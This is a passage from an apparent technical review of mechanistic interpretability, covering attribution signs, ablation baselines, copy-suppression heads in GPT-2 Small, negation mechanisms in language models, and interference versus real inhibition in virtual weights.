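1. **The target.** This should be a logit difference or a unit whose sign cannot flip. If the target is sign-free, multiply the edge by the target's activation and describe the result as support for, or opposition to, the target's current value.
2. **The orientation.** Say which direction counts as positive for each sign-free component. The source's orientation doesn't affect the edge, but readers need it to interpret the source's activation.
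3. **The baseline.** Say whether the comparison is with zero, an average or another prompt. If a different baseline would be equally reasonable, check whether it reverses the sign.
4. **What was held fixed.** This includes attention shares, normalisation scales and other components. Also say whether the total comes from the full graph or a pruned one.
5. **An intervention.** Set the source to its baseline and check that the target moves in the predicted direction, preferably through at least one intermediate step. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* can do this for transcoder features.

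The intervention is worth running twice, once with attention fixed and once with attention free to change. The first run tests the edge itself, and the second includes any effect that works by moving attention. The second can understate a mechanism's importance, because other heads may compensate. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the features that led heads to attend to "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. With attention fixed in the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

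## Testing whether a component suppresses an output

A negative attribution to a logit difference suggests that a component may be suppressing an output on one prompt. Researchers can test this by measuring the component's complete path to the logits, comparing its effect on that output with its effect on alternative outputs, ablating it, and checking that the effect also appears in ordinary text. The last step matters because researchers usually discover suppression on prompts written for a single task, where a component's role can look much narrower than it is.

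The comparison needs at least three outputs. A difference between two logits cannot show whether a component pushes A up or B down, but a third output R can separate the two. If Δ is the change that the component makes to a logit, then

Δ(A) − Δ(B) = [Δ(A) − Δ(R)] + [Δ(R) − Δ(B)]

The first bracket measures promotion of A and the second measures suppression of B, both relative to R. If the component adds 1 to A, −3 to B and 0 to R, promotion accounts for 1 of the total of 4 and suppression for 3. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither bracket. The split depends on R, so it is worth trying more than one. Each R should be a plausible continuation with no special role in the task.

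### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation uses its output on another prompt. If the component contributes c to a logit difference and its replacement contributes c₀, ablation changes the difference by c₀ − c. The sign of this change can therefore depend on the replacement, just as the sign of an attribution can depend on the baseline.

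Suppose c is −1 on the prompt of interest, and the comparison set has two prompts, on which the component contributes +1 and −5.

| Replacement | Its contribution | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +1 |
| Mean | −2 | −1 |
| Value from the first prompt | +1 | +2 |
| Value from the second prompt | −5 | −4 |

Zero ablation suggests that the component lowers the difference, while mean ablation suggests that the component raises it. Both are right, because the component lowers the difference by less than it does on average.

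Averaged over the two prompts, resampling gives a change of −1, the same as mean ablation. The two methods always agree on average for a direct linear path, but they can differ when a nonlinear step follows. Suppose later units compute ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h), which is the absolute value of h. If h is 0.5 on this prompt and either 1 or −1 on the others, equally often, mean ablation sets h to 0 and lowers the result from 0.5 to 0, while resampling raises it to 1. The mean is a value that h never takes on those prompts, so later layers may respond to it in unusual ways.

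Resampling has a different weakness, which Dahiya and Blondin (2026) had to work around in *Copying Before Suppression*. They studied how models learn to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose a head copies "John" and adds 2 to that name's logit. Zero ablation raises the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit by 2. Replacing the head's output with one that copies "Mary" raises this difference by 4, but half of the increase comes from adding the new name rather than removing the old one. An output that copies "Alice" gives the expected increase of 2, but it also adds 2 to the logit of a name that was not previously a competing answer.

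Dahiya and Blondin therefore replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts in which neither name was repeated. They also measured the correct name's logit minus the larger of the logits for the repeated name and an unrelated name. This margin does not improve if the intervention swaps one wrong name for another. They applied the test to Pythia models early in training, when the models give the repeated name a higher logit than the correct one. Replacing the selected heads' outputs raised the logit difference between the correct and repeated names in all four models, by 0.18 to 0.80. The stricter margin also rose in all four, but the rise was clearly distinguishable from zero in only two.

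A measured sign can also reverse as training continues. One experiment on the 160-million-parameter model replaced the entire residual stream at the second "John", in a few middle layers, with its value from a prompt that had a different name there. Early in training, this raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. At the end of training, it lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.33. Random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects both times, so the choice of replacement hardly mattered in this case. The role of the information at that position had changed during training.

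### The negative heads of GPT-2 Small

The best-studied case of suppression comes from the same task. In a 2022 paper, Kevin Wang and his co-authors traced how GPT-2 Small picks the right name. Near the end of the circuit, "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. A few other late heads, the "negative name movers", also attend to the correct name but lower its logit. They make the model worse at the task, though not by enough to change its answer, and it was unclear why training would produce them.

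*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) explained this behaviour by studying one of these heads, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10), on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because a word that has just appeared often appears again. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In the names task, the copied word is the right answer, so the same behaviour seems to favour the wrong one.

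They first looked at the completions where mean ablating the head hurt the model's predictions most. The top 5% of completions accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In a sample of these, 80% met three conditions: the model was already predicting a word from the context, the head attended strongly to that word, and the word was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

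### The evidence in the weights

The head's effect through its OV circuit is given by the matrix W_U·W_OV·MLP₀(W_E), where MLP₀ is the model's first layer of hidden units. McDougall and colleagues used that layer's output in place of the plain embedding because GPT-2 Small relies on it to identify tokens. Each column lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends to one token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the entry for the token's own logit was among the ten most negative of about 50,000 in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", where copying is of little use.

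These minus signs are not arbitrary. Each entry links a token to a logit, so flipping signs inside the model can't change it. Softmax doesn't cause a problem here either, because adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the ranking within a column unchanged.

The QK circuit shows when the head attends to a word. If the residual stream at "and" already predicts "love", it should contain something like the unembedding vector of "love", the row of W_U that produces its logit. McDougall and colleagues used these vectors as queries and the outputs of MLP₀ as keys. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the one for the same token. Similarity between the vectors doesn't fully explain this result, even though GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. When they used MLP₀'s outputs as both queries and keys, the matching token usually ranked much lower, at about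 80th in one version of the test. The head therefore responds more to a word the model is predicting than to the word the model has just read.

The QK result, unlike the OV result, requires first subtracting the average row of W_U from every row. Otherwise, adding the same vector to every row, which doesn't change the output of the softmax, would add a different amount to each key's score and could change which key scores highest.

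The pattern in the weights also holds when the head processes web text. Among pairs of tokens where the head gave the earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases. When it was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was usually a variant of it, such as a plural or a capitalised form. The head therefore seems to suppress a word's variants along with the word itself.

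### What the 76.9% measures

The best-known result about L10H7 is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does. McDougall and colleagues got this figure by keeping only the parts of the head's output that fit the proposed mechanism and replacing the rest with averages. They kept output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those, only the part that lowered the token's own logit.

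They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If D₁ is the average divergence with the stripped-down head and D₂ is the average divergence after mean ablating the head's whole direct effect on the logits, the share explained is

1 − D₁/D₂ = 0.769

So the stripped-down head causes 23.1% as much disturbance as removing the head's direct effect. The figure is not the share of tokens on which the head suppresses copying, nor the share of its benefit to the model. Using the net change in prediction error instead gives 82%, and the absolute change on each token gives 45%. The last figure is lower partly because the head often makes small changes to unlikely words, and partly because it does harm almost as often as it helps.

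The 76.9% is good evidence for what L10H7 writes but weaker evidence for what makes it attend, because the stripped-down version uses the head's real attention shares for the tokens it keeps. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed attention using only the unembedding direction of each context word, the share explained dropped to 25%. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token raised it to 61%. The same stripping procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads that are not negative heads.

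### Calibration and self-repair

L10H7 may help prevent overconfidence. Raising a word's probability above 99% reduces a model's loss only slightly if the word is correct, but can increase it a lot if the word is wrong. Most heads make GPT-2 Small's predictions more concentrated, while L10H7 spreads them out, and McDougall and colleagues report that it reduces overconfidence more than other heads. (Their appendix says that removing it turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one, which is the opposite of what their measurements imply.) They leave open whether the head formed to reduce overconfidence or to correct indiscriminate copying, which improved calibration as a by-product.

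Copy suppression also complicates ablation experiments on other heads. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a logit difference, and a negative head responds by subtracting 1. Ablating the copying head removes the 3, but the negative head also stops subtracting 1 because there is nothing left to suppress. Because of this compensation, called self-repair, the difference falls only from 2 to 0, and the copying head appears to contribute 2 instead of 3.

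McDougall and colleagues measured this repair by ablating three name movers in GPT-2 Small. If a later head contributes x to the logit difference before the ablation and y after it, its share of the repair is (y − x) divided by the sum of these changes over all later components. L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10, together supplied 39% of the repair. Other heads, called backup heads, normally attend less to a name once the name movers have copied it, so after the ablation they attended to it more and copied it themselves.

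The same thing happens when one ablates a negative head. Without L10H7, the unwanted prediction reaches L11H10 at full strength, and L11H10 suppresses it more. A small effect from ablating one suppressor is therefore weak evidence that it suppresses little. One can get a better estimate by measuring the head's effect through its direct path with later heads held fixed, and then ablating the suppressors together.

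### Later tests

Copy suppression also explains the "anti-induction" heads found in earlier research, which lower the logit of the token that an induction head would copy. Across several families of models, heads that did this on random repeated text also tended to suppress the correct name in the names task. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks could easily have concluded that the head was specialized for that task.

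McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in larger models (Pythia models with about 6 billion parameters and Llama 2), but the individual heads in Llama 2 had much weaker effects. On the names task, Llama 2's heads did not divide into positive and negative groups. Larger models may spread suppression over more heads, in which case ablating heads one at a time would miss most of it.

A suppressing head does not always correct the output of an earlier head. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a copying head and a suppressing head in the same layer of a small model. The suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output, so it cannot be reacting to a mistaken prediction. It seems instead to make small adjustments to the dominant head.

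Suppression can also develop late in training. In Dahiya and Blondin's 160-million-parameter model, the head that eventually does most to lower the repeated name's logit gives that name less than 1% of its attention at the stage when the model prefers it. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model, and did the same in two larger models. This recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that training would eventually bring, which is strong evidence that the head causes a large part of it. This head lowers the wrong name's logit, whereas L10H7 lowers the right one's, so "negative head" describes an effect on some logit, not on performance.

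### Negative eigenvalues in head L1H5

A head can also suppress attention to a token without lowering any logit. L1H5 in GPT-2 Small attends from a word to others of the same kind, such as from "red" to "blue" or "cat" to "dog", but hardly at all to the word itself or another copy of it. If the context has no other word of the same kind, the head attends to the start of the text. Mean ablation of its inputs suggests that its attention depends only on the tokens' identities, not their positions.

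For a token with vector x, the score for attending to itself is xᵀ·W_QK·x. Only the symmetric part of W_QK, which is the average of the matrix and its transpose, affects this score. If the symmetric part has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors pᵢ, then

xᵀ·W_QK·x = Σᵢ λᵢ·(pᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector appears squared, so reversing its sign changes nothing, and a negative eigenvalue always lowers the score. A two-dimensional example shows how this can produce the head's behaviour. Let the eigenvalues be 1 and −2, and let "red" be (1, 0.5), "blue" (1, −0.5) and "cat" (−1, 0.5). The first coordinate separates colours from animals, and the second separates words of the same kind. Multiplying the negative eigenvalue by a number α then changes the scores from "red" as follows:

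| α | "red" to "red" | "red" to "blue" | "red" to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

With α = 1, "blue" scores higher than "red" when the input is "red". Removing the negative eigenvalue makes the two scores equal, and reversing its sign makes "red" score higher. "Cat" scores lowest in all three cases.

The same experiment on the real head gives a similar result. Scaling all its negative eigenvalues by 1.1, then 0, then −0.5 makes tokens attend more and more to themselves, and related words still score highly. This supports the proposed mechanism for the scores. However, the experiment recalculates the head's attention map from token vectors alone, so it does not show how the model's predictions would change.

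The number of negative eigenvalues is not evidence of anything special, however. In one analysis of L1H5, 33 of 64 were negative, but nearly every head should have about as many negative as positive ones. The symmetric part of W_Qᵀ·W_K equals

¼·(W_Q + W_K)ᵀ(W_Q + W_K) − ¼·(W_Q − W_K)ᵀ(W_Q − W_K)

The first term can only raise a token's score for itself, and the second can only lower it. If a head has 64 query and 64 key directions, all linearly independent, the result has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. L1H5 must therefore differ from other heads in how its token vectors line up with those directions, whose weights the steering experiment changes.

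### Attention weights that can be negative

Neither L10H7 nor L1H5 can give a token negative attention, because softmax makes every attention weight positive. L1H5 can only bring a weight close to zero, and L10H7 lowers the logits of words it attends to because its OV matrix flips the sign of their contributions. Cog Attention, a 2024 design, allows negative attention weights, which moves the sign from the OV matrix to the attention pattern. A head with an OV entry of +2 for each of two words could give them weights of 0.6 and −0.4, adding 1.2 to the first word's logit and subtracting 0.8 from the second's.

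In a head whose attention weights can be negative, the sign of an OV entry doesn't show whether the head promotes or suppresses a word. That depends on the sign of the entry multiplied by the attention weight. If reversing every attention score also reverses every weight, then flipping the signs of W_Q and W_V together leaves the head's output unchanged, because the first flip reverses the attention weights and the second reverses what the head reads. The two flips also reverse the sign of the OV matrix, so calling the head a copier or a suppressor based on that matrix would be as arbitrary as the sign of a tanh unit. Softmax prevents this because its weights are never negative, which is why the OV evidence for L10H7 is meaningful.

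### Suppression that a small circuit leaves out

Suppression is easy to miss when looking for the smallest circuit that can produce an answer. For the prompt "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that could still predict "her" with all the others removed, and found six. Four carry information about "princess" forward to "lost", and two respond to the verb. The probability of "her" was 0.895 with only these six and 0.586 in the full model, so the removed subcomponents together lower it.

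Bushnaq and colleagues then restored the other subcomponents, wholly or partly, in a combination chosen to do the most damage. Under this adversarial ablation, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. With a randomly chosen combination, the probability was 0.969, so random ablation did not reveal the problem. A search that included adversarial ablation from the start produced a graph of 150 subcomponents, with a worst-case probability of 0.443. They acknowledge that even this graph is incomplete.

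Their explanation is that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but "fail to suppress other computational pathways" that lead to different words. For example, suppose A adds 3 to the logit of "her", B adds 5 to the logit of "his", and C subtracts 5 from the logit of "his".

| Components present | "her" minus "his" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| A and B | −2 |

Removing C alone shows that A is not the whole circuit, even though keeping only A gives the same answer as the full model. C is unnecessary in a test of sufficiency because the test also removes B, which C counteracts. The search is also biased against any component that lowers "her" itself, since leaving it out improves the score. A negative head like L10H7 would be among the first components removed.

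The same mistake can make components that promote the answer look unimportant. In a second example, the model had to close an angled bracket. Removing certain first-stage attention subcomponents from the full model lowered the probability of the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.015. But removing them from the corresponding graph, after everything outside the graph had been removed, left the probability at about 1.

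One difficulty with adversarial ablation is that it can separate parts that always act together. If B and C are both active on every input, one could equally well call them two halves of a computation that does nothing here. The collapse to 0.0005 shows that the six subcomponents depend on the others staying in balance, but does not identify a suppressor. Identifying one would require ablating members of the larger graph one at a time and comparing "his" with a third word, such as "the".

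The prompt "The prince lost" helps show whether the attention subcomponent behind "her" suppresses "his" or promotes "her". The six subcomponents that are enough to predict "his" after "prince" respond to both male and female contexts, and they still predict "his" when run on the "princess" prompt. This suggests that "his" is the model's default and that "princess" adds support for "her". The prediction therefore probably switches to "his" after ablation because "her" loses that support. Measuring both words against a third word would settle the question.

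### Does "not" suppress or construct?

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) concluded that models handle negation both by suppressing the excluded answers and by constructing a representation of the negated phrase, and that construction plays the larger part. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals and birds. The discovery of negative heads had made the suppression explanation popular.

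Zhou and colleagues used 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not". Six models chose the right answer on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation moved the logit difference in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often not far enough to change the answer. They traced much of the problem to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated phrase, such as "bird" after "cannot fly". When they prevented the final token in those layers from attending to anything but itself and the first token, accuracy on negated prompts in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 50.5% to 67.8% at the best choice of starting layer.

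To find out how the models handle "not" when they succeed, researchers examined the outputs of middle attention layers in Llama 3.1 8B. They listed the ten tokens each output promoted most and the ten it suppressed most, and had another language model judge them. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer promoted something related to the negated phrase as a whole, such as "solid" for "not gas". In just over 30%, at least one layer suppressed something related to the word being negated, such as "Europeans" for "not Europe".

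These percentages count examples and do not measure the strength of either effect. The comparison may also be biased towards construction, because far more words fit "not in Europe" than "Europe", so a match among ten tokens is easier to find. The kind of words promoted is stronger evidence for construction, since a mechanism that only pushed "gas" down would not be expected to push "solid" up in the same layer.

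In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues gave suppression a more central role. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and found that eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases they had first answered correctly. The models did this more often when they had been confident. They also found that when negation succeeds in Gemma 3 12B, some heads retrieve "Madrid" less, others strengthen the general idea of a city, and certain hidden units promote a favourite alternative such as "Paris".

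The two accounts use "suppression" to mean different things. In Yoon and colleagues' study, one head gave 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the original question and 9% in the negated one. When negation failed, its attention to those words fell only to 17%. The head promotes "Madrid" less in the negated question, but the result doesn't require it to lower the logit of "Madrid", as L10H7 would. Promoting "Madrid" less and subtracting from its logit can have the same effect on the answer, but only subtraction involves a negative path.

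The interventions by Yoon and colleagues also give less support to suppression than their description suggests. Starting from cases where the model always repeated its original answer, they cut off retrieval by removing what the selected heads brought from words like "Spain". The model still repeated its answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the effect of negation on the selected hidden units had a much larger effect, lowering the rate to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%. Some of the drop from doubling could still be suppression, because they chose the units by their effect on the gap between the two answers' scores, and a unit can widen that gap by lowering the original answer's score. But further tests showed that these units favour particular alternatives over other members of the same category, which points to promotion.

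The two groups disagree more substantially about what the promoted alternative represents. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a meaning built from the negated phrase, while Yoon and colleagues find that the model tends to favour the same few answers whatever it has to exclude. If the favourite is "Paris" and the prompt asks for a city that is not the capital of France, the mechanism promotes the answer it should exclude. The difference may come from the prompts, since "not an amphibian" describes a broad class and "not the capital of Spain" rules out a single answer. Neither group tested the other's prompts. For both kinds of prompt, one could compare the original answer, the chosen alternative and a third word of the same type, and measure how much of the change in preference comes from suppressing the original answer and how much from promoting the alternative.

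## Telling inhibition from interference in weights between features

A virtual weight between two ends with fixed signs has a definite sign, but it may still do nothing useful. Suppose a feature for French text has a virtual weight of −2 to a feature for Python code. Raising the French feature would lower the code feature's pre-activation, so the minus sign is real. But if the code feature would be off in French text anyway, the weight changes nothing, and it would be misleading to say that the model uses French text to inhibit the code feature. Researchers call such weights interference weights. They are common in transformers because a model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, and features that share dimensions become connected whether or not the connection helps.

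### Why shared dimensions create unwanted weights

A network that has to copy five features through a two-dimensional space needs a direction in that space for each feature. One good arrangement spaces the five directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. The virtual weight from one feature to the copy of another is then the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 from a feature to its own copy, 0.31 to the copies of its two neighbours, and −0.81 to the copies of the other two. Copying involves no inhibition, yet 10 of the 25 virtual weights are strongly negative.

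A ReLU and a bias of −0.31 on each output make most of this harmless. If one feature is active at a value of 1, its own copy receives 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, its neighbours' copies receive 0, and the other two receive −1.12, which the ReLU turns into 0. If two features connected by a negative weight are both active at 1, each copy receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, and both features disappear from the output. A negative interference weight can therefore do a lot of harm, but only if the features it connects sometimes occur together.

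No arrangement avoids unwanted weights altogether. If n features pass through d dimensions, the matrix of virtual weights has rank at most d. If each feature also has a weight of 1 to its own copy, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least n²/d. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and averaging over the rest gives

average squared unwanted weight ≥ (n − d) / (d·(n − 1))

The pentagon's average is exactly 3/8, which is the lowest possible. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the unwanted weights must have a typical size of at least 0.20.

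### Interference in toy models

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks of this kind, including one that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions. They call their note informal and ask readers to place low confidence in its claims.

They propose two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight's actual value and its ideal value. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The definitions can give different results. If a weight should be 1 but is 0.7, the first gives an interference of −0.3, while under the second the whole weight may count as real because removing it makes the network worse.

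When the same network was trained twice from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while an interference weight's value in one run was unrelated to its value in the other. A sign that recurs across training runs is therefore some evidence that a weight is real. Weights from tokens to logits are easy to compare because the tokens and logits are the same in every run. Comparing weights between features requires first matching the features of the two models.

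A weight's size is a less reliable guide. In a second network, which passes 128 features through 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. This network learns to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where the matrix A has no negative entries, so none of its negative virtual weights can correspond to inhibition in that function.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups were never active together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them and included very large negative values. The pentagon example would suggest this, since weights between features that are never active together do no harm. Some of the most negative weights in a model may therefore connect such features.

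Interference isn't always harmful, even between features that are active at the same time. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that interference between them reinforces the signal.

Large models have too many virtual weights to remove one at a time, so Olah and colleagues compared some measures that take less computation. One of them, expected attribution, multiplies the weight by the source's average activation, counting only inputs where the target is also active. Like the graphs of active features discussed earlier, this measure misses inhibition that always keeps the target off. Such a weight scores zero, as does a weight between unrelated features. Telling the two cases apart requires removing the weight on inputs where the source is active and seeing whether the target turns on.

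In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the second toy network, but had to freeze its input weights to reproduce the original behaviour. They found that methods that learn a ranking of the weights identified the important ones far better than weight size, expected attribution or how often a weight's two ends are active together. They point out that removing weights one at a time ignores how weights interact. When they kept only the top-ranked weights and removed the rest together, the best ranking gave a lower loss than the intact network.

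### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a small language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for the same thing in a transformer trained on English text and computer code. The one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU hidden units and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Turner and colleagues replaced the hidden units with 4,096 transcoder features and multiplied out the six families of paths described earlier.

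The result was about 331 million virtual weights. There are so many because every pair of endpoints has its own weight, and the families that involve attention have one for each head. With 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions as possible inputs, the attention scores alone account for 4 × 5,120², or about 105 million. Since all 331 million weights come from 2.9 million parameters, training cannot adjust them separately.

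Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. *Effectiveness* measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, in either direction. It approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists the weight's contribution to every logit, and Varₚ is the variance of these contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Adding the same number to every logit does not change a variance, so the score respects the freedom that softmax leaves. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit whose token has probability p, the formula becomes

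effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s²·p·(1 − p)

The weight is squared, so its sign makes no difference. A large weight can be ineffective if its token is never likely when the source is active. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.001 has an effectiveness of 0.0045, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08.

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse. For a weight to a single logit, removal changes the loss on one prediction by

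log(1 − p·(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

where the final sw applies only if the token really does come next. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and a weight contributes either +2 or −2 to its logit:

| Contribution to the logit | Change in loss on removal if the token comes next | Change in loss on removal if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.91 | −0.09 |
| −2 | −1.51 | +0.49 |

A positive weight helps when its token comes next and hurts when another token does, and a negative weight does the reverse. Whether a weight helps on average therefore depends on how often its token comes next. In this example, the positive weight helps on average if the token comes next more than about 5% of the time, and the negative weight helps if it comes next less than about 25% of the time. So you can't tell from a weight's sign alone whether it is helpful.

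### From "IN" to "utions"

One of the study's main examples is how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is a positive one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

If training could set this weight independently, the weight would not stay harmful, because setting it to zero would lower the loss. But changing it means changing the vectors for "IN" or "utions", which thousands of other virtual weights depend on. The harm is also small, because other paths lower the logit of "utions" enough to keep the token improbable. As a result, the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

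Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top and moves "E" up to second place. "T" ranks first, and it follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top weights also go to plausible capitalised endings.

A feature's largest weights sometimes do reflect its function. One feature for Chinese text has its largest positive weights to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Its most negative weights lower the logits of fragments such as "European" and "fran", which makes sense for a feature that signals Chinese. Another feature responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful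 ones.

To see how general this is, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed. So very high effectiveness is good evidence that a negative weight is real inhibition, but moderate effectiveness isn't.

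### How the newline feature uses inhibition

A feature that responds to line breaks in code shows how a feature can select its input mainly through negative weights. It activates most strongly in repeated declarations, such as lists of class members in Java. Its weight from the newline token is only weakly positive and sits well within the bulk of the distribution, although one would expect it to be large. Its most negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, and its largest positive weights come from positions in the text.

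The position weights are misleading because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position of 271 texts. A straight-line fit had a slope of −0.993 and an r² of 0.912, so one input accounted for about 91% of the variation in the other. A test on single weights could make position look important to this feature when it isn't, because removing one input would leave the other uncancelled.

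All the remaining input comes from other tokens through attention. Newlines and other whitespace tokens both attend to signs of code such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. The direct weights then determine which of the whitespace tokens activate the feature.

For example, suppose the feature needs an input of 10 to turn on and attention supplies 11. If a newline adds 0.3, the total is 11.3 and the feature is active. If a whitespace token adds −4, the total is 7 and the feature stays off. Attention would have to supply 14 to activate the feature on that token, so the negative weight in effect raises the threshold. In this example, the newline weight hardly matters, and the feature is specific to newlines because other tokens inhibit it.

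These negative weights are among the feature's most effective and helpful, but the usual attribution would give the −4 no credit because the feature is off. For weights into features, Turner and colleagues instead recalculate the feature's activation without the weight. In the example, removing the −4 raises the input from 7 to 11 and turns the feature on, so the weight gets credit for keeping it off.

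### How many weights a model can lose

If most virtual weights are interference, deleting them might let us read the rest like a wiring diagram. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms).

| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
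|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. Ranking weights by effectiveness also worked clearly better than ranking them by size within each family, except for negative weights from features to logits.

The exception probably arises because the effectiveness formula uses a token's probability with the weight in place. A negative weight that works well has already made its token unlikely, so the weight gets a low score. Suppose a weight contributes −6 to a logit and the token has a probability of 0.001. Without the weight, the probability would be 0.29. The formula gives an effectiveness of 0.018, but the actual KL divergence is 0.33, about 18 times as large. For a weight that contributes +6 and raises a token from 0.001 to 0.29, the formula gives 3.7, but the correct value is 1.4. The formula therefore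 understates the importance of successful suppression and overstates that of successful promotion. This may also partly explain why positive weights had a total effectiveness of 3.62 and negative weights only 1.59.

Even after pruning, the model is far from sparse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights between features, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the measured values were too close to zero to be sure of their sign, but tens of percent of the weights were still clearly helpful. That would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Far fewer would be needed to account for most of the help, since the most helpful 2.4% of weights provided about 90% of the total. But finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for this model.

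Most weights help on some tokens and harm on others, so each estimate used a billion tokens. The scores also measure the effect of removing one weight at a time, without accounting for how weights interact. The calculations for weights that end inside the model would be impractical at the scale of current language models. Turner and colleagues add that some of their transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and that tokens and features may be the wrong units. They suspect that better units would help more than a better score.

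### Reading signs when most weights are zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid the problem by training models with very few nonzero weights. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and then, for each of 20 simple tasks, searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

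The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to follow each sign by hand. When code opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, the model has to close it with the same kind. An early layer produces one signal that is positive for both kinds of mark and another that is positive for double and negative for single. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

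The minus sign for single quotes marks one of two values of a signal rather than inhibition. Reversing the signal along with everything that reads it would make double quotes negative instead. Sparsity still allows such sign flips, because they leave zeros where they are, but it largely rules out mixing units, which would usually fill in the zeros. A single complete path from an opening mark to a closing mark therefore has a meaningful sign, even where it passes through the coordinates of an attention head.

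Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict errors. Their model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that the model would close a flat list with two brackets if an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket, and would close a very long nested list with only one because the length would dilute the average. Both predictions were correct.

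But the circuits may not show what the full model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". That circuit had over 95% accuracy with about 30 parts, while the circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 parts.

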